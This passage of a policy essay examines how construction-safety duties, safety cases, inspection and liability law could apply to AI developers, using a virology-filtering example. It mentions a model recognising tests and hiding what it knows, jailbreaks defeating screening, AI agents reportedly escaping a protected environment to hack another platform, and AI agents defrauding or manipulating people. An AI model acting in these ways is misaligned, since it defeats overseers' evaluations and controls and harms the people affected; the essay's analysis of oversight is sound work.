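"Technically feasible" looks like the safest wording, but the history of a similar standard is discouraging. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe how, in 2010, the European Commission objected to a medical device standard that let manufacturers consider cost when deciding how far to reduce risks. The international standards body then clarified that Europe did not allow economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices complained that it was no longer clear when manufacturers could stop reducing risks. Some consultants told clients to put their economic analysis in a separate document, which let them still consider cost but made regulators less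 likely to see how.

Read literally, a duty to remove hazards as far as "technically feasible" would require a developer to remove all biology from a model's training data. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) avoids this by reading the Act's duties for high-risk systems as stopping where further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate. That interpretation is sensible, but the Act does not state this limit explicitly, and a new law could include it.

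Fraser and Bello y Villarino think the gross disproportion test suits AI because some of its possible harms are very unlikely but extremely severe. Under some versions of the test, the greater the risk, the more a precaution's cost can exceed its benefit and still be required. Suppose that filtering out the virology would remove a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that killed 10,000 people. That would prevent an average of 0.1 deaths a year, worth £226,400 at HSE's current value for preventing a death. Over two years of use, the benefit would be £452,800. The £1 million filter would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but at HSE's factor of 10 for high risks to the public, the trainer would have to spend up to £4.5 million.

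These figures are invented, and small changes in them can reverse the answer. If the chance were 1 in a million, the trainer could leave the virology in. If the same unlikely attack could kill a million people, the filter would pass even the ordinary test. Nobody can estimate such numbers reliably, so the calculation is mainly useful for showing that very little evidence is needed to justify a cheap measure against a catastrophe.

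The calculation also leaves out the benefits users would lose because of the filter. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of a speed limit of five kilometres per hour, which would prevent many accidents but make cars nearly useless. The clause therefore lets a designer count lost benefits against removing a hazard. Since almost every ability is useful to someone, designers could use this allowance to avoid removing anything. To prevent that, the clause excludes benefits that another practicable design would preserve. If the trainer can keep the virology in a separate version for vetted laboratories, it cannot cite vaccine research to justify leaving the virology in the public version.

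American courts would be more familiar with reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases. They judge doctors and lawyers by professional custom instead, which protects someone who follows an established practice even if most of the profession prefers another. Choi suggests that custom arguably fits AI better because methods are changing quickly. Courts would still reject obviously unacceptable practices, and experts would have to testify about what the industry does.

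*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) favours strict liability in the short term, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. One reason is that society did not yet depend on AI, so discouraging its use would do less damage than discouraging medicine. By that reasoning, the case for strict liability weakens as more people come to rely on AI. Choi would later judge developers by professional custom on matters where experts disagree, and by reasonable care where they agree on basic standards.

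Industry custom would be a poor standard for a duty to eliminate hazards, because a few large companies could set the standard courts hold them to. Competition can also lower that standard. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that Google announced it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted so as not to fall behind OpenAI. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which the court found that a tugboat should have had a working radio receiver, even though many tugs did without one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. A court could reason the same way about a £1 million filter.

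A standard of reasonable care would be defensible, but "reasonably practicable" is better for hazards that could kill many people, because it gives extra weight to safety when the estimates are uncertain.

### General principles or detailed rules?

The clause sets a goal and leaves the method to the designer. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting this way and adding more detailed rules as good practice develops. It argues that the risks are changing quickly, that developers are best placed to invent safety measures, and that regulators can judge a company's method more easily than prescribe one. A rule that required a particular filter might also discourage companies from developing a better one.

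Under this proposal, regulators would watch closely how companies complied rather than trust them, because developers' interests differ from the public's. Regulators might work from permanent desks in the companies' offices, and they would need the power to correct the companies. A government that adopted the principles without the oversight would have little more than self-regulation.

Schuett and colleagues wanted requirements on training data to stay fairly abstract because the risks from datasets were poorly understood. That was reasonable in 2024, but later experiments with filtering justify a more specific requirement for virology. A code could require developers to test a filter for listed subjects before training a large model, and to explain any decision not to use it. Developers could still choose the kind of filter. A detailed rule would be premature for a habit such as pleasing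 the grader.

Wasil and colleagues propose that a regulator set a numerical limit on the risk of each kind of catastrophe and require developers to show that their models stay below it. Their illustrative limit for biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. The evidence could come from the model's answers, its inner workings, its training and the company's practices, such as its emergency plans.

The trainer would find it very hard to prove such a low figure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests produce a dangerous answer, it would need about 300,000 independent tests with no failures. The tests would still not measure the chance that a dangerous answer leads to an attack. Wasil and colleagues accept that research on models' inner workings could not yet meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. In practice, a regulator would have to rely on expert judgment or refuse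 almost every powerful model.

A duty to eliminate hazards would still let a developer release a very dangerous model if it could not practicably do more to reduce the danger. A legislator could therefore add a limit on residual risk, as in Article 9(5) of the AI Act, but would then have to decide who sets it. With only the limit, a developer could leave virology knowledge in the model if a classifier brought the risk low enough, as it can under the EU's code of practice.

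### What deployers need to know

The safety file for a building can include the maximum load for each floor. Williams and colleagues suggest something similar for models. Developers would leave a safety margin for the modifications they expect, and tell customers when a change is likely to go beyond it. In the biology case, the trainer might pass on:

- which subjects it filtered out and how the model scored on them afterwards;
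- a warning that web access, or fine-tuning on virology papers, could bring the ability back;
- the tools and permissions with which it tested the model;
- the safeguards that other companies need to keep in place.

The second company would add a description of its own changes. Some details should go only to companies that need them, because a list of jailbreaks that still work would also help an attacker. If the weights are public, the trainer cannot control who reads the information, so it would have to leave those details out.

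Warnings must not become a way to avoid the main duty. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a human operator who takes the blame for an AI system's output that they did not create and may not understand. A trainer could put its customers in the same position by listing many dangers in its terms of use. Under the clause, the trainer must supply information in addition to a safer design, and it remains responsible for everything it can control, regardless of what the contract says.

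### Should one person coordinate safety?

Inside a large developer, one team may choose the training data while another gives the model a web browser. Each might assume that the other has dealt with the risks from virology. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, and suggest mapping everyone's tasks to find gaps and overlaps. A principal designer does a similar job on a building project.

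British clients often appointed the principal designer late or chose someone with little influence over the design. The clause therefore requires the coordinator to be appointed before the main training run and to have authority. A good practical test of that authority is whether the coordinator can delay the run, rather than only raise concerns with the data team.

On a building project the client appoints the principal designer, but the three companies in the biology case have no common client. Under the 2015 regulations, if a householder appoints nobody, the designer in control of the work before construction automatically becomes the principal designer. Based on this rule, the clause makes the company that controls the main training run responsible for the appointment. If several companies build a model together, EU law usually treats the consortium's coordinator as the provider, according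 to Freshfields.

The trainer's coordinator cannot supervise thousands of other companies, so it should mainly be responsible for the trainer's own design decisions and for the information it passes on. When the third company wants to add a browser, it should be able to ask the coordinator what the model might do with one. The clause should make clear that its requirement to cooperate also covers the coordinator's reply. The trainer must keep its own legal duty, or the coordinator could become another liability sink.

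### What if the ability is the hazard?

Critics could object that nobody can remove a hazard that is also a useful general ability. This is largely true of hacking. Dangerous biological knowledge is easier to filter out, but a very capable model might work out the missing facts, and an assistant with a browser could look them up.

The three companies therefore probably cannot eliminate the hazard while selling an assistant that can search the whole web, but the clause would still require them to do quite a lot.

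| Company | First, consider | If that is not reasonably practicable |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Filtering dangerous virology out of the public version | Training the model to refuse, and screening its answers |
| Company that fine-tunes the model | Leaving virology papers out of its data | Adding examples of refusals, and testing the result |
| Company that sells the assistant | Leaving out the browser, or limiting it to approved sites | Blocking searches on dangerous subjects, and screening answers |

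The answer in the middle column will not always be yes. An assistant without the web may be much less useful, and its seller could reasonably keep the browser with good safeguards. But the seller would first have to check whether a limited version would do, and could not keep the browser just because customers like it.

Under this clause, hacking by a general programming model would usually fall in the third column. The developer would then need much the same safeguards as under the EU's code of practice, but would first have to show why it could not remove the hazard. Some developers might claim that none of a model's abilities can be separated from the others. A regulator could ask what experiments they had done to test this. The clause would be stronger if it also required developers to research risks, as British law already requires of designers of articles for use at work.

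### What if nobody agrees on good practice?

The lack of agreed good practice in machine learning is a more serious objection. A developer could spend heavily on one method and later face an expert witness who preferred another. But waiting for agreement could mean a long delay. Britain took 27 years to get from the Wilson committee's report on noise to general regulations.

Choi suggests starting with the practices that nearly everyone rejects. Organisations such as the US Federal Trade Commission have started listing the worst practices in cybersecurity, and he proposes something similar for AI. CITB's red list does the same for buildings. Experts who cannot agree on the best filter may still agree that nobody should publish the weights of a model with advanced virology knowledge without first testing how easily people can misuse it. They could also rule out giving a model payment access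 it does not need.

Such a list would give developers a clear minimum from the day the duty took effect. It would have to be only a minimum, or companies would treat it as many employers treated the 90-decibel limit. Giving the assistant a web browser would probably not be on the list, so the company selling the assistant would have to test what the model could do with the browser and use the results to justify its decision.

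## How could such a duty be enforced?

A government could enforce a duty to eliminate hazards by inspecting developers and prosecuting those that break it, or by requiring them to get approval before releasing a model. People who are harmed could also sue.

| | Inspection and prosecution | Approval | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A regulator | The developer applies and a regulator decides | Injured people, and sometimes state governments |
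| When | At any time, including during training | Before release, and possibly before training | Usually after harm |
| Evidence | Company records, interviews and tests | A safety case | Documents that the court orders the company to hand over, and expert witnesses |
| Sanction | Orders to change or stop, fines, prison | The model stays unreleased | Damages, and occasionally a court order |

### Inspection before anyone gets hurt

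British safety inspectors can act before an accident happens. Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, they can enter a workplace, copy documents and require people to answer questions. If someone is breaking the law, an inspector can serve an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for fixing the breach. If an activity carries a risk of serious injury, the inspector can serve a prohibition notice, which can stop the activity immediately and normally stays in force even if the recipient appeals.

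Such notices would often suit AI better than prosecution, because an inspector can issue one before a model is trained, and a fine two years after training would not remove dangerous knowledge from the model. Suppose the trainer in the biology case is about to start its £100 million training run. An inspector who finds that nobody has considered filtering out dangerous virology could order the company to test a filter first.

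To judge whether the trainer had done everything reasonably practicable, an inspector would need:

- a dated register of hazards, like the one Singapore requires for buildings, with the reason for keeping each hazard that the company did not eliminate;
- a description of the training data and of what the filters removed;
- test results from each stage of training, including the bad ones;
- the safety measures that engineers proposed and managers rejected, with their estimated costs;
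- the model's tools and permissions, and who approved them;
- a log of incidents during testing and internal use.

The dates matter because a company can easily write a convincing justification after something has gone wrong. Even a complete file can mislead. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. It found that "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge had let serious safety problems persist despite formal compliance. Inspectors would therefore have to talk to engineers and repeat some of the tests themselves.

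A legislature could also copy section 40 of the 1974 Act and make the trainer prove that a filter was not reasonably practicable. The case for this is stronger for AI than for buildings. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes an enormous gap in technical knowledge between the leading developers and nearly everyone else, including regulators and academic experts. But a criminal conviction on this basis seems harsh when experts disagree about which measures work, and American prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Reversing the burden only for notices and civil fines would avoid most of this difficulty. It would also encourage good record-keeping, since a company with no records would struggle to prove its case.

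Finding a regulator with enough access and expertise is hard. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to models, but the law it enforces does not rank eliminating hazards above other measures. The UK AI Security Institute has the technical skill to test models before release, but does so by agreement with their developers. The UK's Health and Safety Executive has strong powers, but they were designed for factories and building sites.

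The closest American equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. An inspector who can stop a £100 million training run needs protection from politicians who might want to help or punish a particular company.

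The small number of leading developers makes inspection easier. The EU's safety code was drafted with about 5 to 15 companies in mind, so a few dozen good inspectors could get to know each company well. HSE could never do that with every architect in Britain, and an AI regulator could not do it with every business that fine-tunes a model. The regulator would have to rely on random checks and complaints for those businesses.

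### How a safety case works

Under an approval system, the developer has to persuade the regulator before going ahead. It could do this with a safety case, which sets out a claim about safety, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects them.

For example, the main claim about the web-browsing assistant in the biology case might be that it does not significantly help people without specialist training make a virus more infectious. The table lists three supporting claims, with invented evidence.

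| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the dangerous knowledge | After filtering, it scores no better than chance on expert questions | It recognised the test and hid what it knew |
| The browser does not bring the knowledge back | Volunteers with the assistant did no better than volunteers with an ordinary search engine | Real attackers are more persistent than volunteers |
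| Screening blocks dangerous answers | An outside team spent 500 hours trying to get past it and failed | Someone invents a new jailbreak after release |

The argument is that a user gets dangerous help only if the assistant has or can find the information and the screening fails. The main claim, that users won't get dangerous help, therefore rests on three supporting claims: the assistant doesn't have the information, it can't find it, and the screening works. Suppose each supporting claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the first two is wrong is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The screening must fail as well, so the chance that the main claim is wrong is 19% × 10%, or 1.9%.

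That figure depends on the assumption of independence. If the same unusual way of asking a question both draws out the knowledge and gets past the screening, the chance could be as high as 10%. A regulator should therefore spend much of its time looking for a single weakness that would undermine several pieces of evidence. A model's ability to recognise tests is an obvious candidate.

A safety case can also be bad without anyone noticing. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed the danger. The independent adviser had failed to check the work properly.

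In 2025 Kierans and colleagues argued that developers could still adapt the method from nuclear power, because researchers were getting better at cataloguing the ways AI could cause harm. They accepted that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem less clear than those of a reactor accident. This is a serious limitation, because a catalogue of harms does not help a developer estimate how often they will occur. The nuclear industry has decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has a comparable record of how often refusal training fails.

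Aviation regulators can audit software because the DO-178C standard requires developers to document it throughout its life, which makes each feature traceable. An AI developer could keep similar records of its data, tests and decisions, but it could not explain in the same way what each of the model's billions of weights is for.

### Who checks the evidence?

Outside evaluators can find faults that a developer has missed or would prefer not to see. But Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the main evaluation organisations, and thinks it reasonable to suppose that many of these founders still own shares in those companies. The organisations also rely on developers to give them access to models voluntarily, so they have a strong reason not to upset the developers.

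Manufacturers of building products pay the bodies that certify them, which creates a conflict of interest, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry included certifiers among those it blamed for the fire. A regulator could reduce the same conflict in AI evaluation by choosing the evaluator itself, charging the developer for the work and guaranteeing the evaluator access by law. The evaluator would then lose nothing by reporting bad results, although its staff might still hope for a job at the developer later.

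An outside report can also become evidence in court. A warning the trainer ignored would help show that the danger was foreseeable. A favourable report would help the trainer show that it had taken reasonable care, if the evaluator was competent and had seen everything relevant. But a favourable report should not be a complete defence, for the same reason that following an inadequate code was no defence for the two better-informed companies in *Baker*.

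The US government has begun testing models before release. Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) reports that an order issued in June asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models. But taking part is voluntary and the government cannot block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the testing framework in August and that it covers models' hacking abilities.

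CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later reported that the government had not published the framework. Outsiders therefore could not tell how demanding the tests were. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence, and the same reasoning applies to the tests. A regulator could publish its methods and the reasons for its decisions while withholding details that would help an attacker.

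Thirty days is also short compared with the recent median of 20 weeks for new buildings at the English gateway. A 20-week wait would be very expensive for a developer, but a quick check might do little more than repeat the developer's own tests.

Filtering has to happen before training, so the trainer would need one approval before its main training run and another before release, much like the separate gateways for a tall building. The first approval would also have to cover internal use. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), hundreds of AI agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked into another company's platform, and OpenAI did not discover this for days.

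### Negligence and defective design

Private lawsuits need no new regulator. To win a claim in negligence, an injured person normally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their injury as a result. American judges sometimes express reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, *United States v Carroll Towing*. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

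B < P × L

B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. The £1 million virology filter in the earlier example prevented expected harm worth £452,800, so leaving it out would not be negligent under this formula. Negligence is therefore a less strict standard than a designer duty that uses the gross disproportion test.

A statutory duty on designers could also help injured people win negligence claims. In many American states, breaking a safety statute counts as evidence of negligence or even proves it. In Britain, by contrast, showing that someone broke workplace safety regulations has generally not been enough to claim compensation since 2013, and injured people have had to prove negligence instead.

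A defective design claim is closer to eliminating hazards. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and whether not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. In the biology case, the claimants could point to a filtered version of the model as the alternative. The trainer might reply that filtering would have made the model useless for vaccine research, and the claimants could answer that the trainer should have put the virology in a removable module. Under a designer duty, the trainer would have almost the same argument with a regulator.

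California goes further. Under *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. This works much like section 40, but in a civil case.

These rules apply only if an AI model counts as a product. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if a model is a product, the rules might not cover it when it is used internally, stolen or given away. Negligence can cover all three cases.

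Claimants must also connect the harm to something a person did or failed to do. A 2025 California law stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest that courts examine a system's safety architecture as evidence of whether the people behind it met the standard of care. The court would then look at many of the same records that an inspector would.

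### What the courts have decided so far

In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, the best-known American case, a Florida mother sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had used sexually suggestive language with him. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) describes the dispute in such cases over whether the constitutional right to free speech protects what a chatbot writes.

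In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the claims against Character.AI and Google. She declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not claims about ideas the chatbot expressed. This distinction helps claimants who challenge a design decision. But the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four others, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

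In *Raine v OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped their case with others in California. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the judge put the cases on hold until the court assigned a trial judge. Lawyers were still filing new cases in October and expected them to join the group.

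Other courts have made mostly procedural decisions. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a case about a murder-suicide while the California cases went ahead (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). He reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that the known risks may differ between self-harm and harm to others. In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

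State governments have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* covers a similar case from Texas. The eight attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. Such a claim can succeed without proof of a better design, but it punishes what a company promised more directly than what it built, so a company could reduce its exposure by promising less. Iowa's separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents is closer to a claim about design and development.

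In November, four non-profit groups asked a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, relying partly on the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) describes the aim as stopping the development of advanced AI systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. The groups want the court to act before a catastrophe happens. But private claimants under this law must show that they lost their own money or property, which may be difficult for campaign groups. If they won, a judge without technical staff might have to supervise how five companies develop AI.

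### Should a careful developer pay?

The law professors Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan disagree about what should happen when a developer takes reasonable care and its model still causes harm. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* favours strict liability, which would make the developer pay anyway. The law already applies strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

Weil's main complaint is that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If someone driving a large car runs a person over, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Likewise, a developer that ran all the usual tests would probably escape liability even if releasing the model was a bad idea.

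Ramakrishnan replies that a developer receives only part of the benefit its model creates. Suppose a model for finding security flaws would earn its developer $30 million and save other people $70 million, but would cause $40 million of harm despite reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer would withhold the model because releasing it would lose the developer $10 million, even though society would gain $60 million from the release. Under negligence, the developer could release it.

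Weil expects customers to pay higher prices for anything that valuable. This is a good answer when customers receive the benefits, but a stranger whose bank becomes harder to hack will not pay the developer. If the harm were $150 million instead, the example would support Weil, because a careful developer could still release the model and leave society worse off.

Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging someone to commit suicide, he would let a jury infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. The injured person would not need an expert witness, who might be hard to find because so many experts have ties to the industry. He would also extend the developer's duty to some financial and emotional harm that negligence law usually leaves out, such as losses from an AI sales agent that defrauds customers.

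For most injuries, negligence with these changes seems a better way to enforce a designer duty than strict liability, because the court has to ask what the developer could have done differently. Strict liability gives developers a broader incentive to find safer designs, but it lets a court award damages without identifying one.

Neither rule works well for a catastrophe. If one million deaths would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to prevent a second million. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer that has already caused ruinous harm might take even greater risks before the trial, hoping to earn enough to survive.

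Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. His example is an AI system that manipulates people into joining a dangerous drug trial. The company would pay for the injuries and for the risk that a similar system could have caused a disaster. He acknowledges that this works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. At HSE's value for preventing a death, one million deaths would cost about £2.3 trillion. If a company and its insurers could pay at most £10 billion for each near miss, the damages would cover that amount only if there were more than 226 near misses for every such disaster.

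Nobody knows the true ratio. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be much more than nine times the compensation. If the people in the drug trial received $5 million in compensation, a court could hardly add several billion in punitive damages.

Weil and Ramakrishnan both accept some role for approval or regulation. Weil would consider an approval system as a backstop if near misses turned out to be rare. Ramakrishnan suggested in 2024 that strict regulation might be premature, but he now sees an urgent need for oversight that acts before harm occurs. One of his reasons is that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers or disclosing those they find. Legislators could reduce this problem by making companies pay extra damages if they had not investigated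 a risk or hired independent evaluators, but he doubts this would be enough.

### The European Union's new liability rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 is closer to Weil's approach. An injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software.

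The directive addresses the difficulty of getting evidence. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of a European duty to eliminate hazards could therefore make it much easier to claim compensation. In technically complex cases, the court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove.

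Both the company that sold the assistant and the company that trained its model could be liable, because the directive also covers the makers of defective components. A developer remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce. If the developer is outside the EU, the claimant can usually bring the claim against an importer or an authorised representative.

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not for purely financial loss. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A developer can generally avoid liability if the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. The EU dropped a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in early 2025.

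### Does construction experience support the objections?

One objection to any enforcement system is that regulators know less than developers. Experience in construction partly supports this. England's Building Safety Regulator depended heavily on outside experts, but it became much faster once it reorganised them. AI regulators will find recruitment harder because the companies they regulate employ so many of the specialists. This gap in expertise is another reason to make developers justify their decisions.

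Models also change after release, so an inspection or approval can quickly go out of date. Buildings change too, though more slowly. Grenfell Tower was about forty years old when it was refurbished. England now requires approval for major changes to tall buildings, and an AI regulator could likewise require approval when a company gives a model a web browser or new training in biology. It should not require approval for every small update, because minor work can overwhelm a system designed for large projects, as the building regulator found with internal refurbishments.

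Construction gives little reason to fear that companies will move abroad to avoid such duties, but only because a building has to stand where people want to use it. A more useful precedent is that a British client can become responsible for an overseas architect's compliance. A country could likewise put duties on whoever offers a foreign model to its residents. This would not stop people from downloading weights published abroad. Weil notes that courts may also struggle to collect damages from a developer with no local assets, and suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments.

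The best-supported objection is that duties turn into paperwork. British principal designers were better at collecting information than at changing designs, and some safety files were too long for anyone to use. A safety case could easily end up the same way. Inspectors could make this less likely by testing the model themselves and by asking for a design decision that the safety case had changed. If nobody could name one, the inspectors would have good reason to doubt the rest of the safety case.

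Compensation comes too late for anyone who has died, including on a building site. But construction accidents rarely kill enough people to exhaust a large company's insurance, so most of the industry's experience does not apply to an engineered pandemic. Nuclear power is a better comparison. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the United States has capped liability for nuclear accidents since 1957 at the most the industry can insure. The cap does not limit the damage an accident could cause, so American nuclear plants also need a licence before they can operate.
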